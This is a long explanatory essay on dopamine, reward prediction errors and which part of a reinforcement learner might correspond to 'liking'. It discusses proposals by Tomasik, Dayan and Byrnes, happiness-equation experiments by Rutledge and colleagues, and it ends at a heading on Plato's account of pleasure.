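Some dopamine responses do not look like reward prediction errors. Schultz and colleagues already knew that a new stimulus can set off a burst the first few times it is presented. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that in mice the response to a neutral cue also faded to nothing as the cue became familiar, although the cue had never predicted anything. Painful events also activate some dopamine cells, more often in certain parts of the midbrain. A defender of the theory can say that novelty is mildly rewarding, or that only some of the cells carry the error. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory more complicated than it was in 1997.

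Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a replacement for the prediction-error account of dopamine. A temporal-difference learner predicts what will follow a cue. In their theory, ANCCR, an animal looks back from a reward to learn what tends to precede it, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, they gave sugar water at random times to mice that had never had it. A prediction-error signal should be large from the first drop, because no drop is predictable. The dopamine response instead started small and grew with experience.

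The difference between looking forward and looking back matters when some rewards arrive without a cue. Suppose a light comes on ten times and a drop of juice follows each time, but ten more drops arrive without the light. The light is still a perfect predictor looking forward, but looking back, it preceded only half of the drops.

Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, ran an experiment of this kind on rats, using two cues for two different foods and also giving one of the foods without a cue. The rats then approached less often in response to the cue for that food, and the dopamine response to that cue also fell. A temporal-difference learner can explain part of this. If free food raises the value of the time between trials, a cue raises expected value by less when it appears, so the prediction error is smaller. But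 this should affect both cues equally, because a single value does not record which food was free. As with salt and sugar, the animal seems to track the reward's identity as well as its value.

A newer experiment on mice supports the older theory, temporal-difference learning. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), extra rewards without a cue reduced both the mice's licking at the original cue and their dopamine response to it. Extra rewards that had their own cue did not. ANCCR has trouble explaining this difference, because the original cue preceded a smaller share of the rewards in both cases. Temporal-difference learning can explain it, because only the uncued rewards raise the learned value of the empty time between trials.

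That explanation works only if the learner represents the time between trials in a suitable way. Researchers still choose this representation to fit the behavior, much as Schultz and colleagues had to in 1997, so they can adjust the theory to fit many results that seem to contradict it. The 2025 experiment is a good reason not to abandon prediction errors for ANCCR, but it does not explain why Garr's rats responded differently to the two cues.

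Dopamine may also carry different signals in different parts of the brain. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, toward the back of the brain's movement and habit circuits, while mice learned to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine there tracked how unexpected the mouse's movement was, given the sound, and did not depend on how much reward the movement earned. The researchers call this signal an action prediction error. They propose that it works alongside the reward prediction error found elsewhere, and that it strengthens whatever the animal usually does in a given situation.

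Such a signal would explain habits like Guthrie's cigarette better than any value estimate does. An animal that learned only from this signal would repeat its actions reliably without being drawn to a reward or needing to enjoy one.

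## Which part of a reinforcement learner would be liking

The prediction error cannot be the liking of a familiar reward, because it shrinks to zero as the learner comes to expect the reward. Theorists have proposed other parts of a learner: the reward itself, the critic, a shaping signal that gives an early guess at something's value, and an innate signal that trains the value estimate. Food is a good case for comparing these proposals, because people taste it at once but their bodies take much longer to register whether it was nourishing.

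### The reward itself

The simplest proposal is that liking is the reward r, the number a learner receives at each step. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that even simple reinforcement-learning programs deserve a very small amount of moral concern. He suggests that incoming rewards trigger liking when they become conscious, that the prediction error δ drives learning, and that the program's inclinations to act might trigger wanting.

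He points out that after training, dopamine cells fire at the cue, but people know from experience that most of the pleasure of food comes when they eat it. He thinks dopamine may be associated with pleasure because an unexpectedly large reward raises both r and δ.

The reward fits better than δ because it does not shrink as the learner comes to expect it. But the argument from timing supports any signal that occurs during eating, not only the reward. Tomasik's condition about consciousness also makes this a proposal about felt pleasure, while liking in Berridge's sense may occur without any feeling.

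Hungry rats like sugar more than full ones do, so a reward that never changed would be a poor model of liking. Reward can easily be made to vary with need. Shuvaev's group programmed each reward to equal the need it met, so food gave a hungrier network more reward.

It is harder to say where zero should be. Tomasik shows that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, as long as the program runs for a fixed number of steps. For example, the programmers of clerk B, the one penalized for refusing a bribe, could add 5 to every reward, including those from the audit a step later, without changing its best course of action.

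| | Refuses the bribe | Keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1, then 3 | 1, then −3 |
| Original value (γ = 0.9) | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| Rewards with 5 added | 4, then 8 | 6, then 2 |
| New value | 11.2 | 7.8 |

Refusing is still better by 3.4, so the clerk behaves as before. If liking were the reward, though, the programmers would have turned a painful refusal into a pleasant one. Tomasik finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on such a change, especially as computers store negative numbers, like any others, as strings of 0s and 1s. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who points out that an injured robot would still yell for help after the change.

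If only differences between rewards matter, refusing still hurts Clerk B, because at that moment it gets 2 less than it would for keeping the money. But someone who gets the second-best of two good desserts usually enjoys it, so there must be some neutral point other than the best alternative.

Tomasik considers using the learner's lifespan to find the point that separates pleasure from pain. If a program can end its own run, and ending is worth zero, then negative rewards will make it stop as soon as possible and positive ones will make it continue. He doubts that lifespan is what separates the two, because he would still feel the difference if he knew exactly when he would die. He prefers the idea that an agent seeks pleasant states and avoids unpleasant ones, but it isn't always clear which the agent is doing. A program that balances a pole could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding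 a fallen one.

The taste-reactivity test scores liking and aversion separately, and a single number cannot represent both. This suggests another way to repair the reward proposal, which is to use two separate signals. Tomasik mentions evidence that the brain has separate systems for seeking and avoiding. In a learner with two such signals, each would have a natural zero when it is absent. This would save a version of the reward proposal, but it would not apply to most programs, which receive only one reward number.

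### The critic

Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, lists 13 features that might indicate whether a system has pleasant or unpleasant experiences. One of them is an actor-critic design in which liking is the critic and wanting is the actor. Actor-critic designs are common, so many programs might have this indicator. Campero credits the idea to Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, but their chapter places liking somewhere other than the critic.

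Richard Holton, a philosopher, and Berridge imagine a creature that has to find out which foods are good for it. One of its systems forms wants. It compares each sample of a food with the average of earlier samples and sends out a signal:

signal = (goodness of this sample − average so far) / number of samples, including this one

If a creature's first two strawberries had goodness values of 4 and 6, their average is 5. A third strawberry with a goodness of 8 produces a signal of (8 − 5)/3 = 1 and raises the average to 6. If the fourth strawberry is a 6, the signal is zero, even though nothing is wrong with it. A second system uses these signals to set how strongly the creature responds to strawberries in future, and makes it eat them when it finds them and needs them.

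Holton and Berridge compare the system that forms wants to a critic and the system that controls eating to an actor. Both are part of what they call the wanting system. Pleasure occurs earlier, as one way the creature might register how good a sample is, though they say it is not always involved. They also identify the critic's signal with dopamine, which they argue does not produce liking. Liking is therefore at most an input to their critic, which makes it closer to Tomasik's r.

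Evaluating a food for future use is not the same as enjoying it, though the two are easy to confuse. Holton and Berridge separate the wanting and liking systems so that a creature can learn about a food it does not currently need. A thirsty creature that has had enough sugar might sample a sugary but dry food. It should remember the food for later but keep looking for water now. This example, which Campero also uses, separates evaluating a food from pursuing it.

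The proposal might still be right even though the chapter does not make it. A critic evaluates without acting, and rats without dopamine similarly show liking when they taste sugar but do nothing to get it. However, the critic's main output is the value estimate, V, which McClure and colleagues identify with wanting. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* adjusts learned value for the state of the body, but it too uses the result to explain wanting. V cannot be both wanting and liking if the two can change separately.

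The timing is also wrong. After long training in the juice example, V is 1 from the cue through the delay and 0 after the juice. If liking were V, the monkey would enjoy the wait and stop enjoying itself when the juice arrived. Campero also writes that liking is often tied to immediate sensory experience, and wanting to long-run consequences. This description is reasonable, but it counts against the critic proposal because the critic estimates long-run consequences.

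### A shaping signal

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan keeps the link between liking and evaluation but makes the evaluation quick and provisional. In *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) argues that nutrition is what matters to an animal in the long run, but the animal can't wait for digestion to find out which of its actions were good, because by then it has done many other things. On his account, liking is an early guess at nutritional value, which the animal makes from taste within a second or so.

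Programmers use a similar trick called shaping, in which they add extra rewards to speed up learning. Carelessly chosen rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In one bicycle simulation, the learner learned to collect rewards by riding in small circles. A rider that earns a bonus for every meter toward a goal and loses nothing for riding away from it can keep earning bonuses by circling.

Potential-based shaping prevents this by taking the bonus back when the rider turns around. Each state gets a number, φ (phi), which is a hint about how good the state is. The learner then receives the change in φ as an extra reward. Leaving out discounting, the prediction error becomes

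δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

A rider who moves from a state with a φ of 3 to one with a φ of 4 gains 1 and loses it by going back, so the gains and losses around any loop add up to zero.

To see why the hints do not distort what the learner finally believes, suppose learning has finished, so δ averages zero. Rearranging the formula gives

V(now) + φ(now) = r + V(next) + φ(next)

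Without shaping, the finished learner would satisfy V(now) = r + V(next). With shaping, the sum V + φ satisfies this equation instead, so the sum settles at the true long-run reward as long as φ is zero at the end of each trial. If φ is 2 too high in some state, V ends up 2 too low there, which cancels the error. *IncentRL* (2026) gives the version with discounting, in which the extra reward is γφ(next) − φ(now), and notes that it also leaves the best policy unchanged under the usual assumptions.

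In Dayan's simulation, a morsel of food arrives on three trials in ten, and the gut delivers a reward of 1 several steps after the taste. Without shaping, the learner has to pass that value back one step at a time before it can value a situation that offers food. If φ rises to 1 at the taste and stays there until the gut responds, the learner can use the information at the first bite. If φ fades too early, the value of the situation rises quickly, dips and then recovers.

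#### Three flavors

Dayan also simulated three flavors. One is very sweet but has no nutritional value, another is nutritious but not sweet, and the third is moderately sweet and as nutritious as the second. A shorter version of his simulation, with a learning rate of 0.5 and only one step between the taste and the gut's response, shows how the value of each flavor changes when the learner is offered it.

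| Flavor | Sweetness (φ) | Nutrition (r) | Value after 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials | 4 trials | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nutritious only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.375 | 2 |
| Both, matching | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 1 |

On the first trial with the sweet flavor, φ rises from 0 to 2 when the learner tastes it. The error is 2, so the flavor's value rises to 1. Then the gut detects nothing, φ drops to 0, and the error is −2. The value stored for the moment after tasting falls to −1. On later trials this negative value offsets the rise in φ at tasting, until it reaches −2 and cancels the rise.

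With the matching flavor, φ drops by 1 just as the gut delivers a reward of 1, so the learner has nothing to correct after the taste. The value of the nutritious flavor rises slowly at first because the learner gets no early hint. After one trial the learner values the sweet flavor most and the nutritious one least, and by the third trial the order has reversed. Dayan did not know of any experiment comparing three flavors like these, so the reversal is a prediction.

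#### Feeding the stomach separately

Experiments support the theory. Researchers can separate taste from nutrition with a device they call an electronic esophagus. When an animal licks a spout, the device infuses a different fluid directly into its stomach through a tube. The animal might taste flavored water while its stomach receives nutrients, or taste something sweet while its stomach receives water.

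Dayan concludes from a large body of such work that what reaches the gut has more influence than taste on how much animals eat and how strongly a food attracts them in the long run. Gut signals travel largely along the vagus nerve to the dopamine system, while taste signals take a faster route through the taste cortex and other regions. This fits the theory well, because the slower gut signals drive wanting and the faster taste signals drive liking.

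Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, activates dopamine cells although it has no nutritional value. In one experiment it released as much dopamine as sugar did in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. This is more specific support for Dayan's formula, in which liking feeds into the prediction error, so a sweet taste should activate dopamine cells. The formula also explains why destroying dopamine cells does not change taste reactions, since the change in φ comes before the error and does not depend on it.

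The theory also predicts that the dopamine response to sucralose will fade as an animal learns that the sweetener brings no nutrition, because the stored negative value will cancel the sweetness. The response to an unexpected taste of sugar should last. Equal responses to the two are therefore good evidence only if the animals had little chance to learn the difference.

Researchers disagree about which dopamine pathway carries the gut's signal. Some experiments point to the right vagus nerve and the dorsal striatum, others to the left vagus nerve and dopamine cells that project to the ventral striatum. Dayan's argument needs only some pathway of this kind, so the disagreement does little to weaken it for now. Fructose is a bigger problem for the argument. It can taste sweeter than glucose and is useful to the body, but it apparently produces little signal from the gut, so this supposedly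 reliable measure of nutrition can be wrong too.

#### Pleasure as a loan

Dayan compares liking to a loan that wanting has to repay. Every rise in φ needs an equal fall later, so if liking is the change in φ, the pleasure of a dessert should be followed by an equal amount of displeasure. People do not normally feel this. Dayan could say that φ falls gradually, spreading the displeasure too thinly to notice, but his own simulation shows that a gradual fall makes learning less smooth. He could also say that only the rises count as liking, which is plausible but goes beyond the formula.

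A more serious difficulty is that potential-based shaping makes the extra reward irrelevant in the end, so liking would make no difference to what a fully trained learner values. Suppose two protein shakes have the same nutritional value, but one tastes of vanilla and the other of chalk. With enough experience, the learner should value them equally. But people who have drunk both for years would surely still choose the vanilla one, partly because they enjoy it.

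One response is to count some pleasure as part of the reward itself. Dayan discusses a related idea. Rewards don't come from the outside world, so evolution must have given animals internal ways to evaluate what happens. In a theory by the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, the body has an ideal level for each need, and reward is movement toward that level. If an animal is 5 units short of water and drinks 3, the reward is positive. Drinking past the ideal level produces a negative reward.

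Dayan suggests that r could then be zero at every step, leaving only two shaping functions, one for taste and smell and the other for the state of the body. Reward and shaping would then differ in which signal ultimately prevails. This makes his theory more similar to Tomasik's, but it does not explain why people go on choosing vanilla, which would require taste to have some influence that nutrition cannot cancel.

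The theory also requires the animal to remember which taste the gut is responding to. When experimenters gave animals nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often mixed up which pellet had which effect. Dayan acknowledges this problem. It limits how well taste could guide learning in a real meal, though taste could still be useful.

### An innate signal that trains the value estimate

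Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, treats pleasure as the signal that teaches the brain what to value. He uses "valence" to mean how attractive a thought is, and thoughts with positive valence tend to stay in mind and lead to action. *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* associates valence mainly with wanting, and hedonic tone (his term for pleasure and displeasure) with liking. He gave about a 30 percent chance that he would come to see the account as importantly wrong within a year or two.

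In Byrnes's account, a learned value function guesses the valence of each thought. Innate circuits supply the pleasure signal, and the brain combines the two in a weighted average:

valence = w × pleasure + (1 − w) × learned guess

The weight w varies between 0 and 1. When a thirsty person feels water on the tongue, w is close to 1, so the pleasure signal overrides the guess and the value function learns to match the pleasure signal. When someone works on a math problem in their head, the innate circuits have little relevant information, so w is close to 0 and they use the guess. If one thought then leads to another, the value of the earlier thought moves toward the value of the later one. This is temporal-difference learning with no reward and no discounting.

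The average explains how wanting and liking can have opposite signs. Someone who is cold might go upstairs for a sweater even though the trip is slightly unpleasant. If the pleasure signal is −1, the guess is 3 and w is 0.25, the valence is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 3 = 2, so the person goes.

Byrnes's override mode treats pleasure differently from an ordinary reward. If a massage lasts ten seconds and gives a pleasure of 1 each second, an ordinary reward learner without discounting would add up the pleasure and value the start of the massage at 10. In override mode, the value of thinking about the massage moves toward 1, however long the massage lasts. The next week, the thought of booking another massage seems attractive too, because it has enough in common with the experience.

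In Byrnes's account, positive thoughts persist and negative ones tend not to, so adding a constant to all the pleasure signals would change behavior. The position of zero therefore matters in a way that it does not in Clerk B. This is an advantage over the reward proposal, but it depends on how he thinks valence controls thought, and it would not extend to a program without that control.

#### Friendship and discovery

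One objection is that innate circuits might recognize sugar or a massage, but not friendship or discovery. A critic asked how a hardwired circuit could respond to an email from a close friend or the successful end of a research project. Genes cannot contain a description of either, so it seems more natural to say that people learn to take pleasure in such things.

Byrnes replies that innate drives can respond to thoughts as well as outside events. A person lying in bed who realizes that others like them may feel pleasure immediately, although nothing has happened in the room. Programmers have already built something similar by giving learning programs a curiosity reward that depends on how the program's own predictions change.

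He adds that "innate" applies to the pleasure signal but not to all of its inputs. Dozens or hundreds of learned detectors supply the innate circuits with information about the current thought. If one detector learns to recognize signs that somebody likes you, an email could activate it, and an innate rule could turn its output into pleasure. The genes would need to supply only the rule and a way to train the detector.

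This answers the claim that innate pleasure could not respond to anything abstract. It also makes the account harder to test, because almost any pleasure could come from some combination of learned detectors and innate rules. Byrnes accepts the limit that the genome must have a plausible way to build the rule, and he admits he does not yet know how most social instincts work. The reply is still a sketch for friendship, although there are working examples for curiosity.

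If pleasure can respond to a thought, it does not require receiving anything. The official who gladly hands back a bribe, for example, might take pleasure in the thought of having acted honestly. A theory based only on taste could not explain her pleasure.

### The hundredth taste of a sweetener

An animal is about to taste a sweet, calorie-free drink for the 100th time. Its needs are the same as on the first day. Like Dayan's sweet flavor, the drink has a sweetness of 2 and a nutritional value of 0.

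If liking is the reward, whether the animal likes the drink depends on what counts as the reward. If the reward is sweetness, the animal likes the hundredth taste as much as the first, and its learned value for the drink is 2, so it keeps wanting the drink. If the reward is nutrition, the animal did not like even the first taste. Tomasik's proposal does not settle which of these is the reward, because it starts from a program whose reward is already fixed.

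If liking is the critic's value, V, and the critic has learned from nutrition, the animal does not like the drink at all. The result is even stranger in Dayan's simulated learner, where the value stored for the moment after tasting is −2. An animal whose liking was V would dislike the drink more the better it learned that the drink was merely useless.

On Dayan's account, φ still rises by 2 at the hundredth taste, but the stored −2 cancels that rise when the learner works out what the drink is worth. The animal therefore still likes the drink but no longer wants it. Byrnes does not discuss sweeteners, but his account would probably imply that the animal both likes and wants the drink, because sweetness on the tongue keeps overriding the guess and training it upward. He could add a signal from the gut that trains the guess downward, but whether the animal likes and wants the drink would then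 depend on how strong that signal is.

| What liking is | Liking at the hundredth taste | Wanting just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, if the reward is sweetness | as strong as ever | strong |
| Reward, if the reward is nutrition | none | none |
| Critic's value, learned from nutrition | none | none |
| Shaping signal | as strong as ever | none |
| Innate training signal | strong | probably strong |

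The stomach experiments favor the shaping signal here. Dayan cites work in which the gut's response to sugar could keep animals working vigorously; sucralose does not produce this response. He also reports that learning about a food's nutrition changes how much animals pursue it far more than how much they like it. If so, an animal could lose interest in sucralose and still enjoy it. Scoring rats' tongue protrusions and measuring how hard they work for the drink over the same hundred tastes would test this directly.

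Some people drink diet cola for years, which is weak evidence against Dayan's prediction that wanting fades. Cola often contains caffeine, people drink it with meals that do nourish them, and many of them have a considered desire to avoid sugar. The vanilla shake is a better objection, since the two shakes differ only in taste.

Even a perfect record of the animal's choices would not settle which proposal is right. Dayan notes that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the value estimate at φ and then training normally. A second learner could therefore have no shaping signal and start with a value of 2 for the moment after a sweet taste. It would give the flavor a value of 1 after the first trial, 1 after the second and 0.75 after the third, as in the table of flavors. By the hundredth taste, its stored value would have fallen to zero, and nothing in it would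 respond to sweetness with a positive number. Dayan's learner would still have shaping signals of 2 and −2. He prefers it because brains seem to process taste separately from what they learn about its consequences. The choice between the two therefore depends on anatomy and recordings, as it did when the rats that stopped eating still licked their lips at sugar.

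## Which quantities people's reported pleasure follows

Researchers can ask people how they feel every minute or so while they win and lose money, then check which quantity in a learner rises and falls with their answers. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) did this with small bets in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. In a brain scanner, 26 volunteers made 150 choices, many of them between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to answer "How happy are you at this moment?"

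The volunteers started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but were no happier at the end than at the beginning. Their total winnings therefore could not explain why their happiness ratings rose and fell so much in between.

### The happiness equation

Rutledge and colleagues explained the ratings with a sum over all the trials so far:

happiness = baseline + sum of f^k × (a × S + b × E + c × δ)

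S is the sure amount, if the person took it. If they gambled instead, E is the gamble's expected value and δ is the prediction error, the result minus E. k is how many trials ago this happened, and f is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. For each person, the researchers chose the baseline, weights and forgetting factor that best fit that person's ratings. All three weights were positive on average, and c was larger than b. The equation accounted for about 47 percent of the variation in a person's ratings.

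With made-up weights of 4 for b and 8 for c, two gambles work out as follows.

| Gamble | E | Result | δ | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £2 or nothing | £1 | £2 | +1 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Win £2 or nothing | £1 | £0 | −1 | 4 − 8 = −4 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | −£1 | £0 | +1 | −4 + 8 = 4 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | −£1 | −£2 | −1 | −4 − 8 = −12 |

Getting nothing is a disappointment in the first gamble and a relief in the second. Both feelings fade quickly, since the average forgetting factor was 0.61, which leaves only 8 percent of the effect after five trials.

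The pattern has replicated well. Rutledge and colleagues found it again in a phone game with 18,420 unpaid players. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a preregistered 2021 replication that mostly confirmed the results. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar game to 1,142 people, and prediction errors again had more weight in their ratings than expected value did. Ratings responded less to prediction errors in people with more depression-specific symptoms.

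The positive weight on E does not by itself show that a good prospect feels good. Since δ is the result minus E, the two gamble terms in the example add up to 8 × result − 4 × E. If people cared only about the result, b and c would be equal, and E would still have a positive weight.

A version with 21 people does show it. Half of the gambles they chose ended with the words "outcome added to total" and no result. People were happier after choosing gambles with a higher expected value, even when they never learned what they had won. When they did see the result, a higher expectation made them less happy with it. Rutledge and colleagues point out that an airline could exploit this by announcing an even chance of a six-hour delay before announcing a delay of one hour. With the weights above and hours in place of pounds, the passengers would be 4 points happier than if nothing had happened.

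### Levodopa and reported happiness

Dopamine might be what makes a win feel good, since prediction errors matter to happiness and dopamine cells seem to signal them. The scans did not settle whether it is. Activity in the ventral striatum during the bets predicted later ratings, but Rutledge and colleagues could not show that the bets affected happiness through this activity.

In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being*, Rutledge's group then had thirty healthy adults play a betting game once on levodopa and once on a placebo. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015), people on placebo were happier after large wins than after small ones, but on levodopa small wins made them as happy as large ones. Levodopa also made them gamble more often for gains, regardless of how much the possible prize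 exceeded the sure amount. It did not change how often they gambled when they stood to lose.

Levodopa does not seem to make people happier in general. Liggins, Pihl and colleagues tested two doses in healthy volunteers, and neither changed their positive mood (*The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, 2012). The two findings are compatible if dopamine affects how people respond to a particular win.

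Like the music trial, this is some evidence that dopamine can change reported pleasure, but it is weaker evidence about liking. Unlike sugar on the tongue, money won on a screen appeals to people for what they can do with it later, so the win is partly a cue. If levodopa strengthened the pull of that cue, people might well report feeling happier.

### When people have to learn the odds

People could see the odds in those bets, so they had nothing to learn. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won, but they had to learn from experience which car won more often.

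The researchers first fitted a learning model to each person's choices, using the learning rate that best explained which cars the person had picked. After each race, the model corrects its estimate of a car's chance of winning, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The researchers could then calculate what the person probably expected before every race and use this in a happiness equation.

Suppose someone gives a car an 80 percent chance of winning and it wins. The error in the predicted chance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. The error in the predicted reward is 8 points if the prize was 40 and 2 points if it was 10. Happiness followed the error in the predicted chance much more closely. People took the size of the prize into account when they chose a car, but a larger prize did little to make them happier when they won it. Blain and Rutledge suggest this is because prize size didn't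 help people learn which car was better.

The title of their paper is a little stronger than the evidence. An equation that counted wins and losses but left out expectations fitted the ratings almost as well when the odds were fixed and slightly better when they kept changing. The study does show that a quantity can influence people's choices while having little influence on how they feel. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer pleasure from the rewards a learner pursues.

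### Reward, surprise and the option not taken

Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, compared three theories of what makes an outcome feel good: the reward itself, the reward compared with what the person expected, or the reward compared with what another choice would have brought. The third theory is the closest to what bothers the regretful official, who could have had the money.

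All three theories predict that people feel better when they win more, so a simple correlation between winnings and happiness cannot distinguish them. Parr and colleagues looked at the whole pattern of effects. In the earlier example, happiness rose by 8 for each pound won and fell by 4 for each pound expected. The reward theory predicts an effect of the result only, while the prediction-error theory predicts effects of the result and the expectation that are equal in size and opposite in sign. The pattern is therefore the sum of a reward term, 4 × result, and a prediction-error term, 4 × (result − expectation). Ignoring signs, the effects add up to 12. Reward accounts for 4 of that, or one third, and prediction error for the other 8, or two thirds.

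The first study recruited 101 students and analyzed data from 79. They chose between two abstract pictures, each of which could win or lose them up to $5, and then saw what both pictures had paid. They rated their current feeling just after choosing on some trials and after seeing the results on others. As with the cars, the researchers estimated what each person expected by fitting a learning model to the choices.

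The second study recruited 191 people online and analyzed data from 120 of them. Every result was now a win or loss of $2, and the chance of winning with each picture drifted over time. People now rated how the picture they had chosen, or its result, made them feel, rather than how they felt in general.

| Share of the effects on feeling | Study 1: current feeling | Study 2: response to the picture or result |
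|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Prediction error | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Comparison with the option not taken | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Parr and colleagues had expected the new question to favor reward because it directs attention to the thing received, and that is probably a large part of the explanation. But the payoffs, the odds and the kind of participant also changed, so nobody can say how much of the shift comes from the wording. A study that changed only the question would be easy to run.

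The second question is closer to asking about liking, since liking is a reaction to a reward as it arrives. Taken alone, that study fits Tomasik's proposal that liking is the reward quite well. However, someone asked how a $2 win made them feel may answer that winning $2 is good, and overlook that they felt it less because they expected it.

In both studies, the probability that all three theories contributed was above 99 percent. Prediction error made up the largest part of one answer and almost none of the other, so it would be a mistake to call any one of these quantities the pleasure signal, at least for small sums of money.

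Before the results appeared, people felt better when they had just chosen a picture with a higher value estimate, meaning that they expected more reward from it. Expected reward accounted for 0.16 of the effects in the first study, though the plausible range went down almost to zero, and for 0.38 in the second. Parr and colleagues also included the difference between this expected reward and that of the average trial, which did not reliably explain any of the effects in either study. Otherwise, a defender of the prediction-error theory could say that people felt better because choosing a good picture is itself a pleasant surprise.

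Together with the gambles whose results stayed hidden, this is good evidence that learned value contributes to how people feel. It does not show that the value estimate is the same thing as liking. People enjoy looking forward to juice, but they also enjoy drinking it, when the juice they predicted has already arrived.

### Feeling as a reinforcer

Parr and colleagues also asked whether feelings affect later choices. A picture that pays well usually also makes people feel good, so the effects of the payoff and the feeling are hard to separate. They designed the third study to separate them, recruiting 421 students and analyzing data from 323.

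At the start of each trial, a box on the screen showed either a gain or a loss of $2. The student then chose between two pictures. Half the time, the student got the amount in the box, whatever they had chosen. Otherwise, they got the result of their picture, which was a gain of five cents, a loss of five cents or nothing. After every trial, they rated how the result made them feel. All the pictures had the same odds, but the students did not know this and tried to find the better ones.

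The amount shown in the box changes what a student can expect, but not the value of five cents. If the box shows a gain of $2, the student can expect about $1 on average, so five cents is 95 cents less than expected. If it shows a loss of $2, the student can expect to lose about $1, so five cents is $1.05 better than expected. As predicted, students felt worse about getting five cents when the box had shown a gain.

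They then became less likely to choose that picture again. The box had nothing to do with the picture, so a learner that tracked only what each picture paid would have ignored it. A model that predicted choices from both past feeling and past money gave feeling a weight of 0.51 and money 0.29. When the researchers removed feeling from the model, its simulated players no longer avoided pictures they had seen with a gain in the box.

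In the first two studies, past feeling also predicted choices, but money had about four times as much weight. The pictures in those studies actually differed in how much they paid, which gave money an advantage. The third study favored feeling, but the difference was only just distinguishable from zero. It is safer to conclude that both matter than to rank them.

A skeptic could say that feelings don't influence what people choose. Perhaps the brain compares each result with what it expected, and this comparison separately produces both the rating and the later choice. A program could learn from such a comparison without feeling anything. Parr and colleagues reply that an evaluation that determines how people feel is already one component of an emotional response. That is a reasonable way to use the word "emotional", but it settles the matter only by defining the word that way.

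Their better evidence is that the part of the ratings their model could not explain also predicted choices. If a student felt better after a picture's results than the money and the box could account for, the student was slightly more likely to choose that picture again. A hidden comparison could still be responsible, but only one that the model did not include.

Byrnes's account, in which pleasure trains the learned value, would predict this result. Dayan's would too, at least early in learning, but in his theory the influence of liking on value should eventually cancel out. The students saw each pair of pictures 48 times, but the reported analyses do not test whether the effect of their feelings faded over those repetitions.

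### Enjoying what one is doing

In most of these experiments, people are paid for guessing. A bet with known odds takes little skill, and people may care less about its result than about one that reflects their ability. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, the average correlation between mood and the last three results was only 0.08 in a lottery, compared with 0.21 in a quiz and 0.24 in a reasoning task. The higher correlations still don't show that people enjoy the thinking, because they may enjoy only getting answers right.

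Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, came closer to measuring enjoyment of an activity. They had 33 people choose a box that contained points, then steer a cursor past four barriers to reach it. Only the points affected their pay, and all of them said afterward that they had understood this. They were still happier after a run with no collisions. On a common scale, a clean run had a weight of 0.18 and the points 0.39. The participants did not get noticeably better at steering during the experiment, so they were probably not just enjoying their own improvement.

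This shows that people can take pleasure in doing something well when it earns them nothing. But a clean run counts as 1 in the equation and any other run as 0, so the equation measures pleasure in succeeding. If someone enjoyed the steering itself, even on clumsy runs, that enjoyment would raise all their ratings by about the same amount. It would then be part of the equation's baseline, along with their general mood and whether they slept well. For the main comparison, Chew and colleagues also rescaled each person's ratings to have an average of zero, which removes any constant pleasure.

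The betting studies also explain changes in happiness by events, such as a choice or a win, and a pleasure that lasts as long as the activity does not show up as a change. Wang and colleagues added a term for mood drifting over the session, but it would pick up both growing boredom and growing absorption without identifying either.

A better test would have people steer the cursor in some sessions and watch it move on its own in others, with the same points, clean runs and collisions in both. If people were happier when steering, those outcomes alone could not explain the difference.

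## Aristotle's account of pleasure in an activity

Someone who enjoys steering a cursor enjoys it for as long as they are steering, whether or not they win any points. Aristotle tries to explain this kind of pleasure twice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in Book 7 (chapters 11 to 14) and Book 10 (chapters 1 to 5). Scholars cite his works by the page, column and line of a nineteenth-century edition, so 1174a14 is line 14 in the left column of page 1174. Both times he argues mainly against Plato and his followers, who treated pleasure as a kind of repair.

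### Plato on pleasure as repair

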